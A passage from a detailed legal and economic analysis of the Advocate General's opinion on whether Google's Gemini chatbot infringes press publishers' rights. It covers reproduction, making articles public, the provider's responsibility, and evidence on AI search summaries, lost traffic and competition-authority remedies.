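If robots.txt counts as an effective measure against scraping, the copy infringes. If it doesn't, the result depends on which exception the provider can use. The publisher's reservation rules out the mining exception, so a provider that needs it infringes by copying, even if the answer contains only facts. A provider that can rely on the exception for temporary copies may make the copy despite the publisher's refusal. The press release slightly supports the provider, since it mentions circumvention but not disregard of a reservation. But allowing the copy would be odd when the right is supposed to let publishers refuse, and it would reward providers for ignoring a signal that Szpunar expects them to respect in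 training.

Google says that its ordinary crawlers obey robots.txt. According to its documentation, fetchers triggered by a user generally ignore the file because a person requested the page. For Google, the dispute may therefore be about pages that somebody specifically asked for. The user who asked about the dolphins named the website and described the article, though whether Gemini treated that as a request to fetch the page is a question of evidence. The example shows why a court can't simply ask whether a company generally obeys robots.txt.

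If the chatbot circumvented a site's paywall, the copy it made infringes, even if its answer is harmless. The newspaper that spent six months investigating the minister's secret shareholding would therefore have a claim, though it would have none if it had published the same article openly. It still wouldn't own the fact, so once another site has lawfully reported the finding, a chatbot can take it from there, and a claim over the earlier copy shouldn't prevent that.

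The publisher would have to prove where the answer came from, which is difficult when the answer shares no wording with the article. A detail that appeared nowhere else would be good evidence, and so would the newspaper's server logs. An accurate answer about a widely reported story would prove almost nothing, because the chatbot could have used an open site.

Gemini may be able to use a paywalled article without circumventing the paywall. Many newspapers let Google's search bot read the full text of subscriber articles so that they appear in search results. If Gemini then takes the text from the search index, it has not circumvented the paywall, because the publisher itself supplied the copy. Google could say that its access was lawful. The publisher would answer that it let the bot in only for search. Szpunar's reasoning on consent supports the publisher, since he refuses to infer permission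 for the chatbot from a wish to be found in search. But his formula for unlawful access depends mainly on circumvention, so the publisher would have to rely on the words "in particular" in that formula to cover this case.

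## When answers count as making an article public, and who is responsible

A Gemini answer that closely retells an article may well copy it, but it is much less obvious that the chatbot has made the article available to the public. A newspaper's website shows every visitor the same text, whereas Gemini generates each answer for one user, in a conversation that nobody else sees, and may never produce the same sentences again.

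Publishers have good reason to try to prove that an article was made public as well as copied, because the exceptions for temporary copies and for text and data mining don't excuse making it public.

### A public of separate users

The Court has long accepted that people can form a public even if they receive a work separately. In *SGAE* (2006), a case about televisions in hotel rooms, it took into account successive guests in the same rooms. In *Tom Kabinet* (2019), on which Szpunar advised, a Dutch website sold second-hand e-books to members of a reading club. Each member downloaded a book separately, but anyone could join, and the Court found that a substantial number of people could get the same book, at once or in succession. By contrast, in *BY* (2020), the Court of Justice held that emailing a photograph to a Swedish court as evidence wasn't communication to the public, because the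 recipients were a closed group of court staff.

But Gemini's users all receive different texts, whereas hotel guests watched the same broadcasts and the members of the reading club downloaded the same books. Szpunar therefore proposes looking for the article's form of expression across the answers to related queries (points 210 to 216, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog). If that form is systematically recognisable, the users all have access to the same article, even though their answers differ.

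Suppose 40 people ask Gemini about the Alsórév ferry in one week. It gives 39 of them the facts in new words, in the order a news agency would use. The other person gets the condensed retelling that opens with the crossing and ends with the goat. That retelling is a reproduction if it takes the article's form, but it doesn't make the article available, because the next person who asks almost certainly won't get one like it. If 35 of the 40 had received a version with the reporter's structure, anyone who wanted the article could in practice have got it from Gemini, even if no two versions shared a sentence.

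This fits the definition of the right, which requires that people be able to access the material at a time they choose. They can't really do that with a retelling that appears once in 40 attempts.

Publishers could reply that the service is open to everybody, so its public exists from the first answer. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) similarly argues that disseminating AI outputs, especially through public interfaces, may trigger the right of communication to the public. The case law also considers the number of people reached, not the percentage. If 100,000 people ask about a national scandal and 5% get a close retelling, 5,000 people have read one. It would be strange to say that they aren't a public because the other 95,000 got only the facts.

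A court could avoid that result by reading "systematically" to mean "as a regular product of how the system works", which might describe something that happens in only 5% of answers. But the word could also mean "in most answers". The Court of Justice of the European Union says in its press release only that such answers infringe the right "as a rule", which allows either reading.

### Access, technical means and a new public

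Szpunar's headings follow the elements the Court normally uses. He considers whether the chatbot makes the article accessible to a public, and then whether "specific technical means are employed, or a new public is addressed".

The Court held in *Svensson* that it is enough that people can access a work, whether or not they do. This helps a small publisher, which doesn't have to show that many people asked Gemini about its articles. But users must be able to access something protected. An answer that states only the facts of the ferry closure doesn't give access to the article's form, and adding a link doesn't change that, since the directive exempts links.

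The alternative test, specific technical means, comes from *TVCatchup* (2013). A British website streamed television channels live to people who were already entitled to watch them at home. The Court held that the website needed permission, whether or not the viewers were a new public, because the internet was a different technical means from the original broadcast. In *Svensson*, the articles and the links to them were both on the web, so the links needed permission only if they reached people whom the rightholders hadn't taken into account when they first published. Gemini also works over the internet. Like Company could argue that retrieving and rewriting an article is a separate technical means, but the Court was concerned with how material is transmitted, not how it is edited.

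The remaining question is whether Gemini's answers reach a new public. Google argues that they don't, because when an article is on an open site, everyone who can use Gemini could have read it there. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on Copyright Rules Applying to AI Chatbot* (2025) also reports this argument.

*Renckhoff*, the case about the photograph on a school's website, is the best answer to this. The Court treated the school website's visitors as a new public because the photographer had agreed to publication only for visitors to the travel website. Managing IP's *AI chatbots and copyright* argues similarly that a chatbot, unlike a link, delivers the text itself, a use that authors may not have considered when they published. The analogy is good when the chatbot's answer is a near copy of the article but weaker when it is a retelling, because the school posted the whole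 photograph and nobody had to decide whether it was still the same work.

It is easier to show that a chatbot reaches a new public when the articles are paywalled. In *VG Bild-Kunst*, the Court held that framing reaches a new public if it circumvents the rightholder's measures against framing. A newspaper that sells subscriptions intends its articles only for subscribers, so a chatbot that regularly retells them to everyone else reaches a new public. Szpunar, who was also the Advocate General in that case, would have gone further and required permission whenever one site embeds another's material so that it appears automatically, without a click. The Court didn't adopt his distinction, but it helps explain why he would be unpersuaded by the argument that Gemini's users could have opened the original.

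The Advocate General's proposed answer on making available doesn't distinguish between open and paywalled articles, so he can't think that a publisher has already reached its whole public by leaving a site open. Of the two alternatives in his heading, a new public in the sense of *Renckhoff* better supports treating both kinds of article alike.

### Proving that answers are systematic

Like Company has offered one exchange with the chatbot, which can't show a pattern. A publisher with a better case would still have to decide what to test, and the Hungarian court would have to decide how to interpret the results.

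**Whose prompts.** Records of what real users asked would be the best evidence, but the provider holds them. In the *New York Times*'s American lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI complained that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to obtain "highly anomalous" copies of its articles. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million user conversations with identifying details removed. EU courts can also order a party to produce evidence under its control, and the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights lets member states accept a reasonable sample as evidence where there are many copies. By default, Google deletes Gemini conversations from a user's account after 18 months, so most of those from Like Company's period have probably gone unless Google kept them for the lawsuit.

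A publisher's own tests should also count as evidence. If the right covers what people can access, what matters is how Gemini would answer if they asked, and a test is a fair way to find out. For a local news site it may be the only way, since an article about a ferry, for example, may only ever prompt two queries from real users.

The opinion's wording doesn't imply any particular number of close retellings that would show a system. If 18 of 20 ordinary queries produced one, that would be good evidence, though only about one article. Two of 20 would show copying but hardly a system. Google would also have to be careful with small samples. If 100 test prompts produce no close retelling, the true rate could still be about 3%, which would mean many close retellings of a popular story.

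It also matters whether the court assesses the answers article by article. Suppose a publisher tests 500 articles with one query each, and 400 of the answers closely retell the article. One query can't establish a pattern for any single article, but the full set of results is fairly convincing evidence of how the chatbot treats the publisher's work. Since a press publication is a collection, a court would have some basis for considering the results together.

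A provider may change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Between June 2023 and May 2024, Google renamed its chatbot from Bard to Gemini and also moved it from a model called PaLM 2 to Gemini models. Tests on today's Gemini are therefore very little help in establishing what the chatbot did in that period, and outsiders can no longer use the old Bard. An English judge faced a similar problem in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), where an image generator had produced pictures with Getty's watermarks. She considered the model's versions separately and found limited trade mark infringement for some early ones. She rejected the claim over two later versions because there was no evidence that anybody in the UK had generated a watermark with them.

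Like Company's claim also has a problem with dates. Google opened Bard to users in the EU on 13 July 2023, a month after the alleged infringement began. Szpunar's test refers to a public in the relevant EU territory, and Hungary can have had hardly any such public during that month.

Prompts that ask for a summary of a particular article should count, even though Google could object that the user is more or less ordering a retelling. They are plainly related to the article, and the people who send them are the most likely to have read it otherwise. A court should be more careful with a prompt that tells the chatbot to keep the reporter's order and end on a particular detail. If the article's form reappears only when users describe it, the chatbot isn't systematically supplying it. A prompt into which the user has pasted the article is no evidence that the chatbot makes it available, because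 that user already has it.

### When the provider is responsible

A publisher that has proved all this must still show that the act is attributable to Google. Szpunar would attribute such acts to the provider if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has failed to take appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively.

The second ground closely follows *YouTube and Cyando* (2021). A music producer had sued YouTube over recordings that users uploaded, and the publisher Elsevier had sued Cyando, which ran a file-hosting service, over books. The Court held that a platform doesn't itself communicate its users' uploads to the public merely by hosting them. It does so if it contributes more than the platform, for example in one of these ways:

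- It knows that a specific protected item is on the platform illegally and doesn't promptly remove or block it.
- It knows, or ought to know, that users generally share protected material illegally, and fails to take the technological measures that one would expect of a reasonably diligent operator "to counter credibly and effectively" those infringements.
- It helps to select the illegal material, supplies tools meant for sharing it, or knowingly promotes such sharing. A business model that encourages users to share illegally may be evidence of this.

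Szpunar's formula has no separate knowledge requirement. That seems right, because Google's system fetches the article and its model writes the answer, so Google has both texts. YouTube, by contrast, might not have known what it was hosting, because its users chose and uploaded the videos.

But the same difference makes it doubtful that the measures test belongs here. The Court developed it for a company that provides the means for other people's infringements. A newspaper that prints a plagiarised article can't usually escape liability by showing that it has a good plagiarism checker, and publishers could argue that Gemini's position is closer to the newspaper's. In defence of Szpunar's approach, a language model's output varies, so a rule that made no allowance for safeguards would make Google liable for rare retellings that it had seriously tried to prevent. That is a reasonable policy,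 though a court could also consider those efforts when setting damages.

The two grounds have different effects on the acts in this case. Fetching and copying articles is inherent in any grounded chatbot, so a provider can hardly deny responsibility for those copies. Getting round paywalls is not inherent unless somebody designed the system to do it. The parties would disagree most about close retellings, which publishers regard as the product and Google as a fault.

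Proving that Google made an article available largely proves that Google is responsible. If the article's form is systematically recognisable in Gemini's answers, Google's measures against that are evidently ineffective. The condition concerning those measures matters more for a single reproduction. If Google had taken good precautions and the goat version still reached one user in 40, the answer would copy the article but the act wouldn't be Google's. A user who is a private individual is also exempt. Nobody would then be liable for an infringing copy, which looks odd but is probably tolerable for a rare accident. If the same thing kept happening after the publisher complained, Google would find it harder to call its measures credible.

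Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* describes the opinion as a signal that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles. The measures test is a reason to do so, because working safeguards give developers a defence they would otherwise lack.

### The user's prompt

Google's best general defence against being held responsible is that Gemini produces an answer only when a user enters a prompt, rather than publishing a page about dolphins in advance. A photocopier is a reasonable analogy, because its manufacturer doesn't copy what customers put on the glass.

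The Court has already dealt with a service that acted only on its users' instructions. In *VCAST* (2017), customers of an online video recorder picked an Italian television programme and a time slot. The company's system then received the broadcast with its own antennas and saved a recording in the customer's cloud storage. The Court nevertheless held that VCAST itself was giving customers access to the programmes and needed the broadcasters' permission, and it did not let the company rely on the exception for private copying. Szpunar was also the Advocate General in that case.

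A Gemini user chooses much less than a VCAST customer did. Someone who asks what is happening to the ferry doesn't choose the answer's source, structure or words, and may not know that the article exists. The photocopier analogy fits better when users paste in the article themselves, and then Google's defence seems right. The analogy also fits fairly well when a user has worked hard to defeat the safeguards, because appropriate measures needn't be perfect.

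The Munich Regional Court reached the same conclusion about ordinary prompts in *GEMA v OpenAI* on 11 November 2025. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had produced in answer to simple requests. The court held that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics and made them available to the public through the chatbot's answers. It held OpenAI responsible rather than the users because the company ran the models, had chosen the training data and was responsible for the models' design and what they had memorised. The court considered the prompts too simple to have determined the content.

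The judgment was open to appeal when the court delivered it, and it isn't a precedent for the Court of Justice. It also concerned memorised lyrics, which are protected by copyright and useful only if the wording is nearly exact, so the court didn't have to separate facts from form. Its reasoning on attribution still applies fairly easily to grounding. The court held OpenAI responsible for text that its model had memorised from an enormous quantity of training material, whereas a provider that grounds an answer has fetched the particular article moments before. In *Getty*, the English judge likewise rejected the argument that users were responsible for the watermarks because they had written the prompts.

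The Munich court and the English judge both held the provider responsible without needing to find that its safeguards were inadequate. If the Court of Justice adopts Szpunar's test, providers may therefore fare better than under the Munich approach.

### Google's safeguards

Szpunar's remark at point 238 that Google "seems" to have put appropriate measures in place could decide the case if the Hungarian court simply followed it. It also suggests that he doesn't consider infringement inherent in Gemini's business model, since the measures would make no difference if he did.

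Schrepel lists the remark among the opinion's 34 premises about the market. The opinion cites no source for 18 of them, and its sources for the rest include a Google blog post. He adds that lacking a source doesn't make a premise wrong, so his count is a reason to check the remark rather than dismiss it.

We need to check which infringements the measures prevent. An opt-out lets a publisher withdraw its articles from Gemini, but it doesn't prevent close retellings of the articles that stay in. Google also tells developers that its Gemini models can stop a response that appears to recite existing text. Such a filter is much more relevant and might well catch the near copy of the ferry article, but it would probably miss the condensed retelling, which shares hardly any wording with the original.

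The date of each measure also matters, because a safeguard that Google had in November 2026 is no defence for an answer that Bard gave in August 2023. Google told Bard's early users that it was meant to produce original content, not replicate existing content at length, and that it would cite a web page if it quoted from one at length. A citation helps readers, but it does not prevent copying or replace the publisher's permission. The Hungarian court would need to know what other safeguards were running at the time and how often they failed, and only Google can readily provide that information.

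## Whether answers replace visits, and whether publishers can refuse

Szpunar's view that his interpretation is fair to both sides rests on several factual claims, including his remark about Google's safeguards. Two others matter more for publishers' income. He says that chatbot answers may complement the press (point 233) and that publishers have a strong bargaining position (point 235). If he is right about both, publishers will lose little income from the free use of facts in their articles, and they can charge for access to the articles themselves. If he is wrong about both, they will lose readers to answers that don't infringe their rights, and they won't be able to afford to keep their articles out of those answers.

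### An audit of the market claims

Schrepel recorded each of the 239 points before the proposed ruling in which Szpunar makes a claim about the market in his own voice. Claims about prices, revenue, licensing, bargaining, traffic, substitution, transaction costs and technical measures all counted. A second coder, given broader instructions, then read the opinion without seeing the first list, and the two lists were merged.

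Eighteen of the 34 points on the final list have no citations. The others cite legal scholarship, American rulings, a few official studies, two press reports and two company blogs. Only one cites a figure, for searches that end without a click. The figure comes from a marketing website, and Szpunar notes in a footnote that Google disputes it. None cites a competition authority, although the French, German, Spanish and British authorities and the European Commission have examined dealings between Google and publishers since 2020.

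Schrepel's more damaging criticism is that two of Szpunar's points are in tension. At point 227, Szpunar accepts that blocking Google's bots may make a site harder to find in search, but at point 235 he treats the ability to block as a source of bargaining strength. Schrepel objects that a party's bargaining strength depends on what it can do if there is no deal. He argues that a publisher that blocks Google risks losing the search engine that brings most of its readers, while Google can answer from another publisher's article.

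A publisher has more bargaining power if it can refuse AI answers without losing search visits. Suppose a news site would earn €100,000 a year from readers who arrive through Google, and AI answers take away €20,000 of it. If blocking Google's bots would cost the site €30,000 in search visits, it does better to accept the answers (€80,000) than to block (€70,000), so Google can ignore a threat to block and pay nothing. If the site could instead refuse AI answers without affecting its search listing, and refusing brought its readers back, it would refuse unless Google offered at least €20,000.

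Google would make that offer only if it needed the articles. If five newspapers have reported that the Alsórév ferry is closing and four refuse to let Google use their articles, Google can still get the date from the fifth and tell users. Szpunar's rule makes this easier, because the facts in the fifth article are free to use. The newspapers that refused may not get their readers back, since the answer still appears and gives people what they wanted. A publisher with an exclusive is in a better position until another site lawfully reports the story.

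### In the Advocate General's defence

The Hungarian court asked about intellectual property, not competition. Neither side had asked the Court of Justice to decide whether Google abuses its position in search, and in this procedure the Court interprets EU law without investigating markets. Article 15 also has to mean the same thing for every online service. Most chatbot providers don't run a search engine that publishers depend on, so a newspaper can block them without risking its Google traffic. That makes point 235 much more plausible for those companies than for Google.

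Szpunar could add that other laws can deal with bargaining power. SCL's *Advocate General delivers Opinion on fair compensation* reports that, in his 2025 opinion on Meta, he accepted that member states have some flexibility to make publishers' rights effective, for instance by requiring online services to negotiate. He could also point to Google-Extended, a separate label that publishers can use to refuse Gemini, which Google says has no effect on search.

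This is a good defence of the legal test but a weaker defence of the word "strong". Szpunar didn't need to make a claim about bargaining to interpret "reproduction", but he used one to show that his answer was balanced. Six months earlier, the Court had found in *Meta v AGCOM* that publishers negotiate from the weaker position. It would have been safer to say that an exclusive right gives publishers something to bargain with, and that competition law must deal with any company they can't realistically refuse.

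### Clicks on pages with AI Overviews

Most of the good evidence on visits concerns AI Overviews, which run on a version of Gemini but are a separate product from the chatbot in this case.

The most convincing study is an experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 American desktop users, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. For 374 of them, picked at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap, a change hardly anyone noticed. Another 396 saw Google's normal pages.

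On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks per search on unpaid links to outside websites. People whose summary the extension had removed made 0.61, so the summaries cut clicks by 38%. They also raised the share of searches without any such click from 54% to 72%. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, so the difference is hard to explain by anything other than the summaries. Agarwal and Sen give a slightly larger fall of 39.8% in a later article for ProMarket. They add that people who had seen a summary stayed no longer on the sites they visited than people who had not, although Google says its summaries send better-quality traffic.

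The 38% loss applies only to searches with a summary, which made up about 42% of the total, so the loss over all searches is roughly 15%. The participants didn't make up for it by searching more. But they were volunteers on desktop computers, and the study covers all kinds of websites, not just news. A summary may be much more or much less likely to satisfy somebody looking for a phone number than somebody following an election.

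*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a Pew Research Center study by Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), followed 900 American adults through March 2025. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only about 1% of visits. Pew's panel is more representative than Agarwal and Sen's volunteers, but Google chose which searches got an Overview, and it may have chosen ones that would have led to fewer clicks anyway. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the query. They also had to reload the result pages in April to see which had Overviews, so they may have misclassified some.

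Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared traffic to English Wikipedia articles, whose American readers began to see AI Overviews in 2024, with traffic to the corresponding articles in other languages. They estimated that the summaries reduced traffic by about 15%. Many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States or arrive through other search engines, so the effect on searches that did show a summary was probably larger. But other changes in the same months may have affected English traffic, and a study of an encyclopedia is weak evidence about newspapers.

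None of these studies isolates news, where there is some reason to expect a smaller effect. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries from the United States in March and April 2026. Google showed a summary for only 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions, and markedly lower than average for politically sensitive subjects. Google says that it holds summaries back on rapidly evolving topics. Publishers may therefore lose few visits to a breaking story at first, and more once people start searching with questions about what it means.

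Scrunch's *Surviving the clickpocalypse* does look at news. It found that about 20% of people went on to publishers' sites from searches with a summary, compared with 30% from searches without one. Scrunch attributes most of that gap to the kinds of searches for which Google shows summaries. This is a vendor's analysis of its own data and deserves much less weight than a randomised experiment, but it is still a reason to be cautious about applying the 38% to newspapers.

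For search terms that bring up AI Overviews, the share of searches that ended without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October, according to figures from the marketing firm Semrush cited in AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic*. People may have learned to click past the summaries, or Google may now show them on different searches.

### Evidence on chatbots

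The Gemini chatbot might take more visits from news sites than AI Overviews do, because it shows no ordinary search results below its answers. It might take fewer if people mainly use it for things they would never have looked up on a news site. Nobody seems to have measured its effect on visits to the press.

Agarwal and Sen came closest, by sending a third group of 295 people to AI Mode, which also uses Gemini. Those who kept using it clicked through to publishers much less often than people using normal search. But many uninstalled the extension or found a way round it, so those who remained probably liked AI answers more than most people do. The researchers treat this result as exploratory.

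There is better data on ChatGPT. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, analysed the desktop browsing records of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. Users visited an outside website after 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. This gap does not measure lost visits, because people also use ChatGPT for tasks, such as rewriting an email, that take no visits from newspapers. Sites funded by advertising, such as Like Company's, received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's.

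Shi and colleagues' other finding is more informative about whether chatbots replace searches. On 5 February 2025 OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. The study compared households that gained access with households that had been using Gemini. The first group began to use ChatGPT more, but its ordinary searches showed no detectable change overall. Among households that had previously searched relatively little, weekly searches fell by 36%. So a chatbot with web search does replace some people's searches, even though the effect isn't detectable in the average.

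A test at *The Washington Post* gives some support to Szpunar's idea that answers may complement the press. In autumn 2024 the newspaper tried AI answers in its own search tool on a sample of 37,561 readers. About 11,000 of them saw an answer above the usual results, citing up to five of the newspaper's articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that the answers diversified readers' collective attention and increased their consumption of shared information. The groups differed slightly before the test, but adjusting for this hardly changed the estimates.

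The experiment shows that an AI answer can lead people to read journalism, but not that Gemini's answers do, because the *Post*'s readers were already on its website, the answers used only its articles, and the newspaper kept every visit. It might even support licensing, since answers seem most likely to complement a newspaper when the newspaper controls them.

Scrunch also found that people were 20.5 percentage points more likely to visit a news site in the week after a chatbot conversation about news than after one about something else. People who ask about the news are presumably already more interested in it, so this is very weak evidence that the conversations caused the extra visits. AdExchanger reports that ChatGPT sent publishers 1.2 billion referrals between September and November 2025, about 50% more than a year earlier, but doesn't think these offset the losses from search.

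On this evidence, Szpunar's "may" at point 233 is defensible as a statement about what AI answers can do, but it looks optimistic as a description of Google's services. The only randomised test of AI Overviews found that they replaced visits, and no comparable evidence shows the opposite for Gemini.

### From lost visits to lost income

A lost visit costs a publisher money, but none of these studies measures how much. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cited, and Google's own advertisements continued to appear beside the summaries. Many publishers therefore have income at risk. The value of a missed visit depends on the advertisement and on whether the reader might have come back or subscribed.

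Xu and colleagues also cite a survey by the trade body Digital Content Next, in which premium publishers reported a median fall of 10% in visits from Google Search over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. For a site that gets 40% of its visits from Google, a 10% fall means 4% fewer visits overall. A newspaper funded by subscriptions could absorb this more easily than a free site like balatonkornyeke.hu.

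Some publishers have lost far more, though it isn't always clear that AI is the reason. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff. Google introduced AI Overviews only in May 2024, two-thirds of the way through that period, and changed its ranking system that August. Readers' habits have also been shifting for years. A publisher seeking damages would have to separate these causes. Like Company would have to do so for a chatbot that was then new, and for months before AI Overviews were available in Europe.

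Lost income would not prove infringement, since an answer can lawfully replace an article if it takes only the facts. AI Overviews usually combine several pages, so most would probably pass Szpunar's test for answers. A publisher could then lose many visits and have no one to sue. Being able to refuse access therefore matters more than being able to sue, at least for ordinary news.

### What refusing costs

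*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studied 30 large newspaper websites, about three-quarters of which blocked AI bots at some point from mid-2023 onward. It compared the sites that had blocked the bots with those that hadn't yet or never did. Within six weeks of blocking, weekly visits were about 7% lower than they would otherwise have been. It found no sign that publishers blocked because their traffic was already falling, and most publishers that blocked changed nothing else in their robots.txt files.

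The estimate is rather uncertain. Three sources of traffic data gave similar figures, but for two of them the margin of error includes zero. After about 20 weeks the researchers could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. They found no fall in traffic among publishers ranked between 101st and 500th, which are closer to Like Company in size, though traffic estimates for small sites are less reliable. Their main explanation is that chatbots mention a newspaper less often if it blocks their crawlers, so fewer people think of visiting it. That process seems too slow to explain a 7% fall in six weeks, particularly in 2023, when chatbots sent publishers very few readers.

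These newspapers were mostly refusing OpenAI and similar companies while keeping their place in Google Search. The study ends before Google launched AI Overviews, so it provides little evidence about refusing Google itself.

In 2014, during the *VG Media* dispute over the German press publishers' right, Axel Springer tested refusal by stopping Google from showing text extracts and pictures from four of its websites. After two weeks, the company reported that visits from Google Search had fallen by nearly 40% and visits from Google News by about 80%, and it gave Google a free licence. Few publishers could have sustained such losses for long, though the test was short and Springer wanted to demonstrate Google's power.

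Licensing deals suggest that some publishers can bargain with companies other than Google. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *Bild* and *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's bots but block others, and attributes this to licensing agreements. This closely matches the situation described in point 235, where a newspaper withholds its articles and somebody pays for them. However, all four are famous titles with large archives. Agarwal and Sen warn in ProMarket that smaller publishers lack the bargaining power to get such deals, so licensing could concentrate money and visibility among the companies that already have both. OpenAI has little reason to negotiate with a site about Lake Balaton if it can get the same facts from a national newspaper.

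### What competition authorities have done

France has the longest record with the press publishers' right. When it introduced the right in 2019, Google announced that it would show extracts only from publishers that let it do so for free, and most publishers agreed. In April 2020 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, ordered Google to negotiate in good faith. It fined Google €500 million in 2021 for failing to comply, and in 2022 it accepted commitments on negotiation that bind the company for five years.

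In March 2024 the Autorité fined Google another €250 million for breaching those commitments, and Google did not contest the facts. Part of the decision concerned Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. Google had used publishers' content for Bard without telling them, and until September 2023 it gave them no technical way to refuse this use without affecting how their articles appeared in its other services. The Autorité found that this made it harder for publishers to negotiate payment. It left open whether the press publishers' right covers such a use, a question the Court of Justice must now decide.

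This finding is the hardest to reconcile with Szpunar's point 235. It concerns the same chatbot and overlaps with the period of Like Company's claim. It also partly supports him, because the Autorité's objection on this point ended when Google introduced a separate opt-out.

Google launched AI Overviews, its AI summaries in search, in France on 22 July 2026. In August the French daily newspapers went back to the Autorité to complain, as Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026) reports. They want it to force Google to pay for the summaries, according to Stanciuc's *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (2026). The complaint is too recent to prove anything about traffic or bargaining.

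The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, has been more cautious. It declined to act on VG Media's complaint in 2015. In December 2022 it closed a case about Google News Showcase, a service through which Google pays selected publishers, after Google changed its terms and agreed, among other things, that taking part would not make it harder for publishers to enforce their press publishers' right. The case concerned an older product, so it is only indirectly relevant to AI answers.

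In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and without letting them refuse unless they give up access to Google Search. Schrepel describes this as the same conduct as in the Gemini case. This slightly overstates the similarity, because the investigation concerns AI features in search, not the chatbot. But it does examine whether publishers can refuse, which the Advocate General takes for granted in point 235.

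The investigation is still open. On 29 October 2026, five French trade associations added a complaint (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). Their public statement contains no traffic figures, though they say they have collected evidence. In July 2026, the Commission also fined Google €460 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on the largest online platforms, and ordered changes affecting nine of its search services. That decision doesn't cover AI Overviews (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

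Britain has gone furthest towards a practical remedy. In June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers withdraw from AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover (its personalised feed) without leaving the search results or dropping in the ranking. According to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026), Google must also credit publishers with clear links and let them keep their content out of fine-tuning, the later training that refines a finished model. It has nine months to comply, until about March 2027. The same month, the CMA separately required Google to rank ordinary results objectively, according to Saran's *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search* (2026). Publishers need that rule too, because they would struggle to notice if Google quietly demoted them after they opted out.

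MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out Of AI Search* (2026) reports that the CMA thinks publishers will be better placed to negotiate content deals. Stan's *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026) reports that Google said it would extend the new control worldwide. If the control works as promised, publishers could refuse AI answers and keep their search traffic, which would remove much of the tension between points 227 and 235.

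The Commission evidently has doubts about the opt-out. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that in July the Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use it and what would persuade them to. Publishers that leave the AI answers may disappear from the part of the page that people read first. Agarwal and Sen add that even if a publisher opts out, a summary built from other sites still keeps readers away. In their experiment, links inside the summaries accounted for only about 8% of clicks, so publishers also gain little by staying in.

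In an interim order of 8 October 2026, Turkey's competition authority required Google to let news sites leave AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying in search. Rijo (2026), in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*, says that publishers also won non-discriminatory terms that reflect the value of their content. A publisher whose articles Google can easily replace needs a rule on terms far more than another opt-out.

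### Findings that would test the balance

The new opt-out allows a useful test of point 235, because some publishers will use it and others won't. If those that opt out keep their search traffic, and Google then pays a reasonable range of them to opt back in, Szpunar is right about bargaining. If they keep their traffic but nobody makes them an offer, publishers can refuse but can't bargain. If hardly any dare to opt out, his worry at point 227 was justified, but his conclusion at point 235 wasn't. Publishers that opt out will differ from those that don't, so the Commission would learn more by having Google switch the answers off for randomly chosen news sites.

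Point 233 needs an experiment on the Gemini chatbot itself, limited to questions about the news. It should count visits over several weeks, since somebody who gets an answer today may go to the newspaper's site tomorrow. It should also compare answers that report only the facts with answers that closely retell an article, which none of the existing studies does. If close retellings keep far more readers away, Szpunar has drawn the line in a sensible place. If both kinds keep away about the same number, publishers could win every case about recognisable form and still lose most of the visits, and his balance would depend almost entirely on whether they can realistically refuse Google.
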